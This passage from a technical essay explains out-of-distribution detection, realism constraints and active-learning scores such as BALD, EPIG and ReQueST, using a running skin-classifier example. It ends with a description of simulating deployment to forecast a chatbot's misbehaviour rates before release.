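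The transformations in the proofs are also contrived, and the authors concede that people rarely choose a format in order to fool a density model. But cameras, compression and resizing do change the format, and nobody tunes them for spotting anomalies. I take the proofs to rule out a guarantee that density works, but they leave open how well it works with a particular format and set of foreign inputs.

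A third objection is that the models are simply not good enough yet. Le Lan and Dinh discuss concurrent work that assumes normal and foreign images never overlap and blames the failures on errors in the learned density. In that case better models should help, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found no strong association between the quality of a generative model and its ability to detect foreign images. The paper illustrates this with normal inputs that follow a bell curve around 0 and foreign inputs that follow one around 2, both with standard deviation 1. A model centred on 0 is exactly right, and it gives a random foreign input a lower density than a random normal one 86% of the time. A model centred on −1 fits the data worse but succeeds 92% of the time, because it is centred further from the foreign inputs. (The percentages are a calculation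 from the paper's set-up.)

### Testing for typicality

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, built a practical test for neural networks. It averages −log p(x) over a batch of inputs and compares the result with the average over the training set. To set the tolerance, they repeatedly draw batches of the same size from held-out normal data and measure how much their averages differ from the training average.

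With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and all batches of ten such images, with false alarms on about 1% of normal batches. It did much worse on CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in different categories, flagging only about 20% of batches even with 150 images per batch. With a flow trained on celebrity faces, the average likelihood of CIFAR-10 images was closer to the training average than the average likelihood of unseen faces was, so no tolerance could have rejected the CIFAR-10 images and kept the faces.

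Batches don't help much when a search has to evaluate one image at a time. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) concluded that nobody had yet made typicality work for single inputs from general distributions.

An input can also pass the test and look nothing like a sample. In the 1,000-dimensional example, a list with 31.6 in the first place and zeros everywhere else has the right radius. With a fair coin, every sequence of tosses is equally probable, so all of them are typical, including a thousand heads in a row. Theis therefore describes typicality as necessary but not sufficient for realism. Adjusting an image to make it typical under such a Gaussian model may change only its contrast.

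### Comparing two likelihoods

A likelihood ratio divides p(x) by the density of the same input under a background distribution, which describes how unnatural inputs might arise. A change of format multiplies both densities at each input by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. If the background in the earlier example is uniform over x, the ratio is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1, both before and after the switch to x⁴.

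The background is hard to choose. If its density is 3x² instead of uniform, the ratio is 0.74 at 0.9 and 6.7 at 0.1, and the ranking reverses again. The developer has replaced an arbitrary choice of format with an explicit guess about what unnatural inputs look like. This is an improvement because other people can criticize the guess, but the guess can still be wrong. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) found that methods which use perturbed copies of the normal data to represent foreign inputs fail on some datasets. A background of artificially noisy clinic photographs would probably not help much with a mole that a patient has darkened with an eyebrow pencil.

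Theis proposes the most general background possible, a mixture of every distribution that a computer program can describe. The resulting score, where a high value means unrealistic, is

U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x)

where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A thousand heads from a fair coin have −log₂ P = 1,000, but a very short program can print them, so U is close to 1,000. An ordinary sequence of tosses has no description much shorter than itself, so its U is near zero. Plain likelihood cannot tell these two sequences apart.

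No program can calculate K(x) in general, but the size of a compressed file is a rough substitute. Theis cites work by Serrà and colleagues, who subtracted the size of a losslessly compressed image, such as a PNG file, from −log₂ p(x) and found that the problem with foreign datasets virtually disappeared. The result makes sense if simple images get high likelihoods largely because they are simple. But PNG detects only some kinds of regularity, and Theis leaves open whether anyone can make such a score robust enough for a search to optimise.

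Kim instead compares each input with a stored bank of normal examples. The less an input resembles the bank, the more the method disturbs it before passing it to the flow. On standard benchmarks, this made normal inputs rank above foreign ones again. The method worked even when the flow received meaningless noise in place of the original image, which suggests that the comparison with the bank accounts for most of the method's success.

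### Scoring features instead of pixels

Part of the problem is that pixel likelihoods depend heavily on smoothness, contrast and other low-level properties that unrelated images share. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) cites several works that give this explanation. A developer can instead pass each image through a trained network and score the image's features, the numbers the network computes internally. Two photographs of the same mole under different lamps may differ in every pixel but have similar features.

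A score computed from features cannot detect anything the features leave out. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a few black pixels, which are plainly abnormal in the image but may barely change the features. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to cause a mistake, look almost normal but change the features drastically. Scores in feature space also depend on statistical assumptions. Some methods define a typical range for each feature as if its values followed a bell curve. *TSRE* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2025) found that many features have noticeably lopsided values, so the range can include abnormal values and exclude normal ones. The argument from changes of format also applies to features, since they are another format.

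Jaziri and colleagues extend an earlier proof about the limits of any single score. Suppose a score measures only the average brightness of an image. Replacing each photograph in a collection with static of the same brightness would leave the scores unchanged. More generally, the proof shows that if many different inputs share a score, moving probability among them produces a different input distribution with the same distribution of scores. A test that uses only that score then flags the altered distribution no more often than it raises false alarms on the original.

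In their experiments, common detectors separated foreign images from CIFAR-10 well, but the scores for different kinds of foreign image overlapped heavily. This may not matter to a developer who only wants to reject images, but one who wants to ask for a new photograph when the first is blurred, and to call a dermatologist when the lesion is of an unfamiliar type, needs more than one number. Jaziri and colleagues propose collecting several measurements while a diffusion model removes noise from the image. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) likewise criticises likelihood ratios and typicality for relying on one or a few numbers and proposes keeping many likelihoods from inside the model. However, its method judges batches, so it does not directly provide a score for single images.

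### How often generated test inputs are valid

Software testers already use programs that generate inputs, and some have checked how many of the generated inputs are valid. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it one of the task's labels. This is a weaker requirement than realism, because a dog with digitally altered colours may look unrealistic and still be recognisable as a dog.

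The researchers tested five generators, all of which try to produce images that a classifier gets wrong, on three image-classification tasks. Two change pixels directly and two make changes inside a generative model. The fifth converts a handwritten digit into a set of curves, alters the curves and redraws the digit. The researchers used two automatic validators and 220 people from a crowdsourcing platform to judge the results. Both validators use a network that learns to compress and rebuild the classifier's training images, and they reject a generated image if the network rebuilds it badly.

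The automatic validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people 78% of the time. If both figures applied to the same images, people could have accepted anywhere from 62% to 94% of them, so the 84% is not a reliable estimate of how many people would accept. The validators had trouble with visually complex datasets and with simple images that differed from the training data but that people still found valid. The second weakness would matter for the skin classifier, because a validator trained on clinic photographs might reject real phone photographs.

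The correct label also changed in some of the valid images, which could also happen with the learned snow models. If a generator turns a 3 into an 8 but keeps the label 3, the test counts the classifier's correct answer of 8 as a mistake. A tester who includes such cases will overestimate how fragile the classifier is.

An image generator that works well when sampled freely can still produce invalid images when a search chooses its internal settings. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) describes such a search. Some settings produced images that looked like noise, which did not happen with free sampling, and the researchers found no way to prevent it. A probe that searches this way, or that uses likelihood as a penalty, needs a separate check on its outputs.

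Newer image generators make subtler mistakes. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) sorts the flaws in generated pictures of people into five groups: impossible anatomy, a shiny or plastic style, objects that could not work, violations of physics, and details that do not fit the culture shown. The study also found that human curation affects how photorealistic the images are. If someone at the skin clinic discards bad images before a test, this changes the distribution just as data cleaning does, and the developer should record it too.

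### Checks on a sampler

The developer can mix generated phone photographs with an equal number of real ones and train a classifier to tell them apart. For the best possible classifier, Theis gives the relation

share correct = 1/2 + TV/2

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. If a classifier gets 80% right on fresh images, the distance is therefore at least about 0.6, allowing for sampling error. A result near 50% is encouraging but may only mean that the classifier is weak. Dermatologists should try the same task, since they may notice a lesion with an impossible border that the classifier misses.

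Judging each image on its own does not reveal a lack of variety, because every image would look real even if the sampler only copied the same 20 real photographs. The developer should search for near-duplicates, including copies of the training data, and compare the share of each known group, such as older phones or darker skin, with its share in the records. Someone also has to relabel a random selection of the generated images without seeing the intended labels.

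### Checks on a score

The developer should first test a score on images that are easy to make and obviously wrong: a flat colour, static, and real photographs that have been blurred or faded towards grey. If blurring improves the score, the score probably favours simple images. The developer can then save the same photographs in another format or colour scale, refit the score, and check whether the ranking stays the same.

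Real but uncommon inputs need a separate check. Suppose a developer sets a threshold that rejects 1% of natural photographs, 5% of the photographs come from phones, and all the rejected ones are phone photographs. The score is then rejecting one phone photograph in five, which the developer would miss by looking only at the overall rate. It also helps to test the score on several foreign collections, including some that closely resemble the normal data, because a score that rejects pictures of house numbers may still accept pictures of an unfamiliar skin disease.

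Before using the score in a search, the developer should run a separate search that looks only for the highest-scoring images and have a dermatologist examine the results.

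## Searching for uncertain inputs within realistic data

A dermatologist who labels a random sample of photographs mostly confirms answers that the skin classifier already got right. The same hours of labelling can improve the model more if an uncertainty probe supplies the photographs, either by picking them from a collected pool or by generating new ones. With either method, the model may be most uncertain about inputs that no patient would send. Researchers encountered a version of this problem more than thirty years ago when they let a program generate its own questions.

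### Questions that people could not answer

A membership query is a request to label an input that the learner has made up. In theory these queries are powerful, because the learner can find the boundary between two classes by repeated halving. Suppose it blends a photograph of a harmless mole with one of a suspicious mole to find the mixture at which the label changes. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. A learner that can only pick existing photographs can't narrow the range beyond the gap between two of them. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, note that for some problems, including a straight boundary in two dimensions, the error falls exponentially with made-up queries but only polynomially with queries from a pool of existing inputs.

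Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units Using Examples and Queries*, tested a query method on artificial functions. It learned 200-bit parity (whether a string of 200 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones) to 99.7% accuracy in 30 minutes of computing time. A formula can answer any query about such a function, however strange. In 1992 Baum and Lang tried handwritten digits, with people supplying the answers, and got poor results.

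*Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) describes that experiment in detail. The program started with one image of each of two digits, such as a 5 and a 7, and needed to find where on the line between them one digit turned into the other. Baum and Lang expected people to make mistakes if blended images flashed up one at a time, so they let each person scan through the images with a mouse and click on one that seemed to be at the edge of recognisability. The resulting classifier did worse than three methods that learned from additional real examples. It also did worse than a rule that ignored the clicks and put the boundary halfway between the two starting images, at right angles to the line joining them. It beat only a randomly tilted boundary through the midpoint.

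*Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a typical query as a "random-looking blur" between a 5 and a 7, and reports that people's answers were very inconsistent. Repeated halving makes such queries likely because each answer moves the next image closer to the boundary, where people are least sure. A blend of a 5 and a 7 resembles both digits, whereas static resembles neither, and the images that fill most of the input space in a flower-sorting example from *Textual Membership Queries* (2018) contain no flowers.

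Bary thinks later researchers drew too broad a lesson from the experiment, because marking the exact point where a 5 becomes a 7 is unintuitive and the program had no further real examples to learn from. Both objections are fair. The experiment shows that people answered one kind of made-up question badly, but they might answer other kinds better.

Most researchers responded by abandoning made-up queries and choosing from real data. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, explains that inputs from the real distribution are sure to be sensible, even if nobody can write that distribution down. Angluin and colleagues instead let people answer "I don't know". In one version of their theory, the finished classifier may then give those inputs any label, on the grounds that their labels don't matter. A third response, which Bary develops from work by Awasthi and colleagues, is to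 let the program make only small changes to a real example, such as replacing one word in a sentence.

Better image generators also help, though not reliably. *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models* (2017) describes a program that shows people a row of generated images running from one class to another, and they mark where the class changes. The paper tested how consistently ten people did this on ten rows from each of three datasets. They agreed that only one row of house numbers was inadequate, but they saw no change in half the rows of shoes and handbags.

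Inputs don't need to be natural when an experiment, rather than a person, supplies the label. Settles describes a laboratory robot that mixed growth media for mutant yeast and recorded whether the yeast grew. Any mixture, however unnatural, gives a usable label because the yeast either grows or doesn't, whereas a dermatologist may have nothing useful to report about an unnatural photograph. Letting the robot choose its own experiments cut the cost of materials a hundredfold compared with random experiments, and threefold compared with always running the cheapest one.

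### The BALD score

Choosing from a pool guarantees that someone collected each input, but a large pool can contain some very odd ones. Whether a probe picks them depends on how it measures uncertainty. A widely used measure is BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. It takes a set of models that all fit the labels so far, such as an ensemble, and calculates

BALD(x) = H[average prediction for x] − average over models of H[prediction for x]

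where H is the entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain a prediction is. A 50% chance of "suspicious" has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 99% chance has 0.08 bits. The first term is the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if someone revealed which model was right, so it corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty. The difference is epistemic. If every model gives a blurred photograph a 50% chance, both terms are 1 bit and BALD is zero. If half the models give 99% and the other half 1%, BALD is 0.92 bits.

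BALD also equals the amount of information that the label of x is expected to provide about the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. But developers usually want good predictions, and maximising information about the parameters may not improve the predictions that matter.

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the two can differ. Its example uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. The heights of the curve at two points a distance d apart have a correlation of e^(−d²), which is 0.37 at a distance of 1 and about 0.0001 at a distance of 3. Each label gives the height at one point plus some noise, and the goal is to predict the curve between 0 and 1.

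Someone now collects M labels at the points M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². The noise is as large as the variation in the curve, so each label provides half a bit about the curve, and with M = 10 the labels provide about 5 bits in total. But every label is at least 9 away from the region of interest, so together they provide less than 10^−70 bits about the curve's height at any point there. As M grows, the BALD score goes to infinity and the information about the predictions of interest goes to zero.

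The same example shows why BALD favours remote points. The first label provides half a bit wherever it is, so BALD does not favour placing it between 0 and 1. Suppose the first label is at 0.5. A second label at the same point would provide only 0.29 bits, because the first already provides some of the same information, while a label at 10 would still provide half a bit. Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021), in *Test Distribution—Aware Active Learning*, point out that in a similar one-dimensional problem the BALD score is highest infinitely far away. The formula does not include an input distribution, so the score does not distinguish remote points from useful ones.

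### Averaging over a target distribution

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose a different score, the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. It measures how much the label of a candidate x should reduce uncertainty about the label of another input x*, which comes at random from a target distribution p*:

EPIG(x) = E_{x*∼p*}[ I(y; y* | x, x*) ]

Here y and y* are the unknown labels of x and x*, and I is their mutual information, the expected number of bits that one label provides about the other. Kirsch and colleagues credit the idea to MacKay's 1992 work, which used another name for it.

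To estimate the score for a classifier, the developer draws a few hundred target inputs and runs every model in the ensemble on the candidate and on each target. If the models that classify the candidate as suspicious also tend to classify a particular target as suspicious, a label for the candidate provides information about that target. The score is the average of this information over the targets. Estimating it takes more computation than BALD, roughly in proportion to the number of targets.

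The two scores can disagree. Suppose four skin classifiers fit the existing labels equally well. Input A shows a mole under a tattoo, which the developer's written commitment excludes, and input B is an ordinary clinic photograph. The table gives each model's probability of "suspicious" for both inputs. To keep the arithmetic short, each model gives every ordinary photograph the same probability as B.

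| | Input A | Input B and other ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| Model 2 | 0.99 | 0.4 |
| Model 3 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Model 4 | 0.01 | 0.4 |

For A, half the models give 99% and half give 1%, so BALD is 0.92 bits, as before. For B, the average prediction is 0.6, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The models' individual entropies average 0.85 bits, so BALD is 0.12 bits. A probe that uses BALD therefore selects the tattoo for the dermatologist to assess.

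If the target distribution contains only ordinary photographs, EPIG for A is zero. If the dermatologist calls A suspicious, models 1 and 2 become much more credible than models 3 and 4. But each pair includes one model that gives ordinary photographs 0.8 and one that gives them 0.4, so the average prediction for an ordinary photograph stays at 0.6.

If the dermatologist calls B suspicious, models 1 and 3 become twice as credible as models 2 and 4, because they gave that label twice the probability. The average prediction for other ordinary photographs then rises to 0.67, whereas it falls to 0.5 if the dermatologist calls B harmless. The expected entropy across both answers drops from 0.97 bits to 0.95, so EPIG for B is 0.02 bits. This gain is small, but a label for B is more useful to this developer than one for A.

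The result depends on the target distribution being right. Suppose that some tattooed moles arrive, and that labelling one is as informative about the others as labelling B is about ordinary photographs under the same assumptions. The mutual information between two tattooed moles is then 0.86 bits. If they make up more than about 2.3% of the targets, EPIG ranks A above B. A developer who excludes tattoos when they make up 3% of uploads would therefore label the wrong photographs, and could not detect the mistake from the score.

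### What EPIG changed in experiments

Bickford Smith and colleagues first compared the scores on a two-class problem with two-dimensional inputs. Each run started with two labelled inputs per class and selected more from a pool of 100,000 until it had 50 labels. They ran each method 100 times. BALD did much worse than random selection because it kept picking points at the extremes of the pool. EPIG performed well with the same pool.

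In a related test, BALD's accuracy got worse as the pool grew. A larger sample from the same distribution usually contains more extreme points, and BALD favors them. The input distribution did not change in this test, so the fault was in the score. For a less artificial case, the paper cites work by Karamcheti and colleagues on models that answer questions about images, where BALD failed to beat random selection until the researchers had removed a substantial part of the pool.

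The next experiments used three standard datasets (telescope readings, satellite images and spoken vowels), with a limit of 300 labels and two kinds of model. EPIG clearly beat BALD in some cases and matched it in others. For the telescope data, the researchers had to choose a target distribution. One class makes up 35% of the dataset but is the majority in reality, according to the documentation. The documentation gives no figure, so the researchers assumed 75%.

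They then tried three versions of the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST:

- In the curated version, all ten digits were equally common in the pool and in the target.
- In the unbalanced version, the target was even, but each digit from 5 to 9 was ten times as common in the pool as each digit from 0 to 4.
- In the redundant version, the task was to tell 1s from 7s, while the pool contained all ten digits equally. If the probe picked any other digit, the label was "neither".

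EPIG did better than BALD and random selection in all three versions. Its lead over BALD was largest in the redundant version, where eight out of ten images in the pool were irrelevant to the task. A probe that selects images only for the information they give about the model's parameters can use up its budget learning to recognise irrelevant digits, such as 3s and 8s.

### When the developer has no target sample

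EPIG needs a sample of target inputs but not their labels. This helps when privacy rules let the clinic run the models on patients' phone photographs but not show them to outside experts. The developer can use the phone photographs as targets and ask the experts to label archive photographs. Kirsch and colleagues give an example from biology, where the targets might be complex human proteins whose structure is hard to determine, while the pool contains simpler proteins that scientists can crystallise.

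A developer who knows only how common each class will be can reweight the pool. Suppose 20% of the lesions in the archive are suspicious, but only 5% of lesions in use will be. A photograph gets a weight of 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25 if the model gives it a 100% probability of being suspicious, and 0.95 / 0.80 = 1.19 if the model gives it a 0% probability. The weights depend on the model's predictions, which may be poor early on. Reweighting also assumes that suspicious lesions look the same in the archive as in use. It cannot correct the share of phone photographs, because "phone" is not one of the labels.

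A developer who has no information about the target distribution can draw target inputs from the pool itself. EPIG still performed strongly on all three MNIST versions when the researchers did this, probably because an extreme input resembles few others in the pool, so its label provides little information about a typical one. Drawing targets even from a messy pool therefore makes the probe less likely to select the strangest inputs.

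This is encouraging for developers who have no better sample, because a pool can stand in for the target even when it contains extra inputs. But the evidence comes from small images of digits, and every pool contained the inputs that mattered. A pool fails when those inputs are missing. For example, an archive with no phone photographs gives them no weight, so the probe would cover them only by accident.

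Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that removing unlikely inputs from the pool before using BALD is not a general solution. One reason is that density is an unreliable guide to whether an image is unrepresentative, as the experiments with house numbers showed. Another is that an unlikely input can still be worth labelling. A textbook photograph with an arrow pointing at the lesion may be very improbable as an upload, but if the lesion resembles those that patients have, labelling the photograph could improve predictions for those patients. A density filter would remove the photograph, while EPIG could keep it. However, EPIG judges relevance from the models' own predictions. If every model has learned to ignore lesions that appear next to an arrow, the photograph will score low however useful its label would be.

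### ReQueST

A pool may not contain the situation a developer needs to ask about, particularly if that situation is dangerous. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, therefore returned to made-up queries, with a learned model of the world to keep them realistic. Their method, ReQueST, trains a reward model, which predicts how a person would rate an agent's behaviour. The agent then acts to get a high predicted rating. A query is a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions such as a short video of a car on a track. The method works as follows:

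1. The researchers let an agent take random actions and record what happens. They train a generative model p(τ) on the recordings, which learns where episodes start and how each state follows from the last state and action.
2. They train an ensemble of four networks to classify each move as good, unsafe or neutral. The acquisition function J(τ) measures how useful a trajectory would be as a query, for example by how much the networks disagree about it.
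3. A program searches for the trajectory that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ). For images, it adjusts a compressed description with 8 or 32 numbers and a decoder turns this into pixels.
4. The user labels each move in the trajectory.
5. The researchers retrain the networks on all the labels so far, and the process returns to step 2 until the user is satisfied with the reward model.

The term λ log p(τ) is a realism constraint. It lowers the score of trajectories to which the generative model assigns low probability, and the weight λ determines by how much.

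As a made-up example, suppose that trajectory A has J = 0.92 and log p = −20, while trajectory B has J = 0.12 and log p = −10. With λ = 0.05, A scores −0.08 and B scores −0.38, so the program shows A to the user. With λ = 0.1, A scores −1.08 and B scores −0.88, so the program shows B instead. The choice switches at λ = 0.08.

For each move, Reddy and colleagues measure disagreement by how far each network's prediction is from the ensemble's average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With equally weighted networks, this is mathematically the same as BALD, so without the realism constraint it also takes no account of which inputs occur. The constraint fixes this by accounting for how realistic the query itself is, while EPIG measures whether the answer would help with realistic inputs. The textbook photograph with an arrow could therefore score well under EPIG and badly under a realism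 constraint.

ReQueST also generates queries with three other acquisition functions. One finds behaviour with a high predicted reward, so the user can correct the reward model if it is wrong. Another finds behaviour with a low predicted reward, to collect examples of unsafe states. The third finds trajectories unlike those the user has already labelled.

### Navigation and driving

All the experiments used simulated users, which are programs that supply the correct label. In the navigation task, an agent moves around a square with a goal region near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. It starts at the lower left in training and at the upper right in the test, so it rarely comes near the trap in training. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that could request labels only for places the agent had visited. The agent acted at random in one method and followed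 the current reward model in the other.

ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe state as unsafe, and the resulting agent never entered the trap. The other methods did not learn to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST also corrected a mistake in its reward model. The first labelled examples were neutral at the lower left and good a little further up and to the right, so the model predicted high rewards all the way to the upper right corner. A query there got the label "neutral", and later high-reward queries clustered in the goal region.

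In the driving game, the agent sees a car from above in 64-by-64-pixel images. The simulated user labels moves onto new stretches of road as good and moves off the road as unsafe. ReQueST again did better than the two other methods, even though training and test episodes started the same way. Reddy and colleagues attribute this mostly to the variety of its examples, since the other methods rarely left the road and so gave the user few unsafe examples to label.

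Drawing trajectories at random from the generative model, without any search, did significantly worse in the driving game and took more queries to learn the other tasks. The search therefore improved results beyond what the generative model achieved alone.

ReQueST showed no advantage in familiar conditions. Simpler methods did as well or better when the navigation agent was tested from its training position, and also on a digit-classification task. Real examples were more useful there than made-up ones. The navigation task was also designed to favour ReQueST, with its one danger in a place the other methods almost never reached. The results show that made-up queries can find such a danger when the search has access to the whole square, but not how often real tasks are like this.

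### What happened when λ changed

Reddy and colleagues tested several values of λ. At λ = 0, the search can choose each state freely, even if no action leads from one to the next. Images still have to come from the decoder. At the setting they label λ = ∞, the search chooses only the initial state and the actions, and the generative model determines the later states.

| Task | Difference between training and test | Best λ |
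|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits 5–9 in training, 0–4 in the test | Intermediate |
| Navigation | Opposite corners of the square | 0 |
| Driving | None | ∞ |

The setup nearly guaranteed the navigation result. Each query was a single move from the starting corner, and a real move covers at most a hundredth of the square's side, so with λ = ∞ the user would see only positions right beside the start. With λ = 0, the search could propose a jump straight into the trap, which is impossible in practice but easy to label. The researchers tried only these two values and describe the task as a sanity check.

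The digits experiment had more room for a compromise, helped by an image generator that the researchers had trained on all ten digits, including the five missing from the classifier's training task. The generator could therefore draw a realistic 3 even though the classifier had never been given a label for one. A skin clinic whose generator was trained only on clinic photographs would not have that advantage with phone photographs.

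In the driving game, the search produced incomprehensible trajectories even when constrained by a large λ. The researchers also had to start each query from a real recorded state and limit how the search could change what followed. They used λ = ∞ for the main driving results.

They also removed each acquisition function in turn. Removing disagreement hurt performance on the digit and navigation tasks, where the ensemble estimated uncertainty well. In navigation, the queries chosen by disagreement clustered around the edges of the goal and the trap, which helped the model learn their shapes. In the driving game, removing the search for low rewards hurt performance most, because unsafe states were rare unless the program searched for them. The search for novelty helped at first with digits, but later wasted queries on grainy images that looked much alike. Disagreement alone is not always the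 best way to find unusual cases, even with a suitable λ.

### Choosing the weight

With λ = 0, the search can return queries that people cannot judge. With a very large λ, it returns inputs much like the training data and misses the unusual cases that would justify a search. An intermediate value can avoid both problems, but the best value depends on how many queries people can answer.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that at λ = 0 each answered query provides 0.9 bits, but dermatologists can answer only 10% of queries. A hundred queries then provide 9 bits. If a moderate λ gives 0.5 bits per answer and 80% of queries are answerable, a hundred queries provide 40 bits. If a very large λ gives 0.1 bits per answer and all queries are answerable, a hundred provide 10 bits. The ReQueST experiments could not measure the share of answerable queries, because their simulated users always returned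 a label. For digits, the simulated user was a program that compared the image with labelled examples, so it would label even a blur between a 5 and a 7. With human users, the best λ might well be higher.

Log p also combines rarity with unreality. If phone photographs make up 5% of the records and clinic photographs 95%, phone photographs are 19 times rarer, which lowers their log p by about 2.9. A penalty of 2.9λ seems fair for an input that is uncommon but real. But image densities can differ by thousands of bits because of contrast or smoothness, as they did between animals and house numbers. In that case, a λ small enough to keep contrast from dominating the score would hardly penalise rarity. A change of image format could also change the best λ.

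A very large λ also causes a problem if the search can adjust the whole image, because the search then moves towards the densest point, which may not resemble any real input. In the digits experiment, the density came from a bell curve over the eight numbers that describe an image, so a large enough λ pulls every query towards the same central image.

The developer of the skin classifier could set λ by generating perhaps 50 queries at each of several values and showing them to dermatologists in random order, with "cannot judge" as one of the answers. They could then choose the smallest λ at which most queries are answerable, and keep the unanswerable ones to see what the search is exploiting. It would also make sense to set a separate λ for phone photographs, so that the more common group does not crowd them out. These steps won't find kinds of input that the generator cannot produce, such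 as a mole darkened with an eyebrow pencil, so testers have to look for those by other means.

### Choosing questions for language models

Chatbot developers face a similar choice when they collect preferences. They show a person or another model two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model on the answers. Labels cost money, so several recent methods choose which pairs to label. These methods select from collected prompts and language models' responses to them, so the realism of a query depends on the prompts and the models rather than on a penalty like λ log p.

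The methods differ in which pairs they select for labelling. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties, pairs whose responses have almost the same reward, because they are the most ambiguous. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability p that people prefer the first response is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in reward. The information one label provides about d is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a tie and about 0.045 when d = 3, so a label on a tie provides about five and a half times as much information.

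This calculation assumes that people answer near-ties as the formula predicts. Baum and Lang's volunteers, who also had to judge cases at a boundary, are a reason for some caution. If annotators who can't decide pick the longer response, extra labels on near-ties will train the reward model to score longer responses higher.

Active preference learning (APL), an earlier method, does almost the opposite at this stage. It selects the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs of responses whose estimated rewards differ most. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared APL with random selection in online direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of its own responses without a separate reward model. With the same number of labels per round, APL struggled to improve on random selection, possibly because random pairs from a good collection of prompts already follow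 the target distribution. Random selection was a strong baseline for curated MNIST for the same reason.

Other researchers have put more effort into estimating the reward model's uncertainty. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a network that represents a whole distribution over reward functions to identify which judgements more data would settle. An existing pipeline sometimes instructs models to express how confident they are. *ActiveUltraFeedback* left that instruction out when building its pool of responses, because the annotation step could give lower scores to responses that express doubt. That makes the labels cleaner, but the reward model is then trained on fewer hedged answers, which a chatbot for health questions would presumably need to give quite often.

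A stronger language model can also judge the pairs on which a reward model is uncertain. The method in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) uses these verdicts immediately to train the chatbot. The paper describes adding them to the reward model's training data as a natural extension, which would complete the cycle of asking, labelling and retraining.

A language model used as a judge may behave more like ReQueST's simulated user than like a person, returning a verdict even when the question makes no sense. If a probe selects two garbled responses to a prompt that was cut off halfway, the judge's verdict will still enter the training data. Developers can show people a random sample of the pairs the probe selected, let them answer "cannot judge", and compare how often they do so with the rate for pairs drawn at random.

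## Forecasting a chatbot's failures from past conversations

The developer of the skin classifier had to forecast its errors from the records of a different service. OpenAI releases a new model for ChatGPT every few months, so it can define realistic inputs for the next model as the conversations people had with the last one. In June 2026 it published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which describes deployment simulation, a method that uses these conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The paper compares the forecasts with what happened after release.

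### How the simulation works

Safety tests mostly use prompts that people wrote or selected because they were difficult. A model that fails 10% of such prompts might fail one ordinary request in a thousand or one in a million, since nobody knows how common the difficult prompts are. Deployment simulation starts from ordinary conversations instead:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each message and everything before it (the prefix) and discard what came after.
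2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to the list and freeze the graders, which are language models with fixed instructions for labelling replies. The share of replies that get a given label is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

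Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for the price of a train ticket and then for the cost of five tickets. The simulation might keep the conversation through the second question and replace the old model's answer to that question with one from the new model.

If D_Y is the distribution of prefixes h from the current model Y, the forecast rate of misbehaviour c for the new model X is

r_c(X → Y) = E_{h∼D_Y}[ probability that X's reply to h gets label c ]

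This has the same form as the average error under a distribution, with a grader's label in place of the loss. The arrow points from the model that writes the reply to the source of the prefixes, so 5.4 → 5.2 means GPT-5.4 continues conversations people had with GPT-5.2.

Freezing the graders prevents a change in labelling from being mistaken for a change in the model, but it doesn't make the labels correct. A grader that misses half of all harassing replies will miss half both before and after release, so the forecast can match the measured rate while both are too low.

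The simulation also stops after one reply, so it cannot show how users would respond to the new model or how the conversation would continue. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

### Which conversations count

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, around 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded Temporary Chats, conversations by OpenAI employees, and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex, and the API, which other companies use to build products on the models. They also excluded every conversation with a file attached, because their software could not process them.

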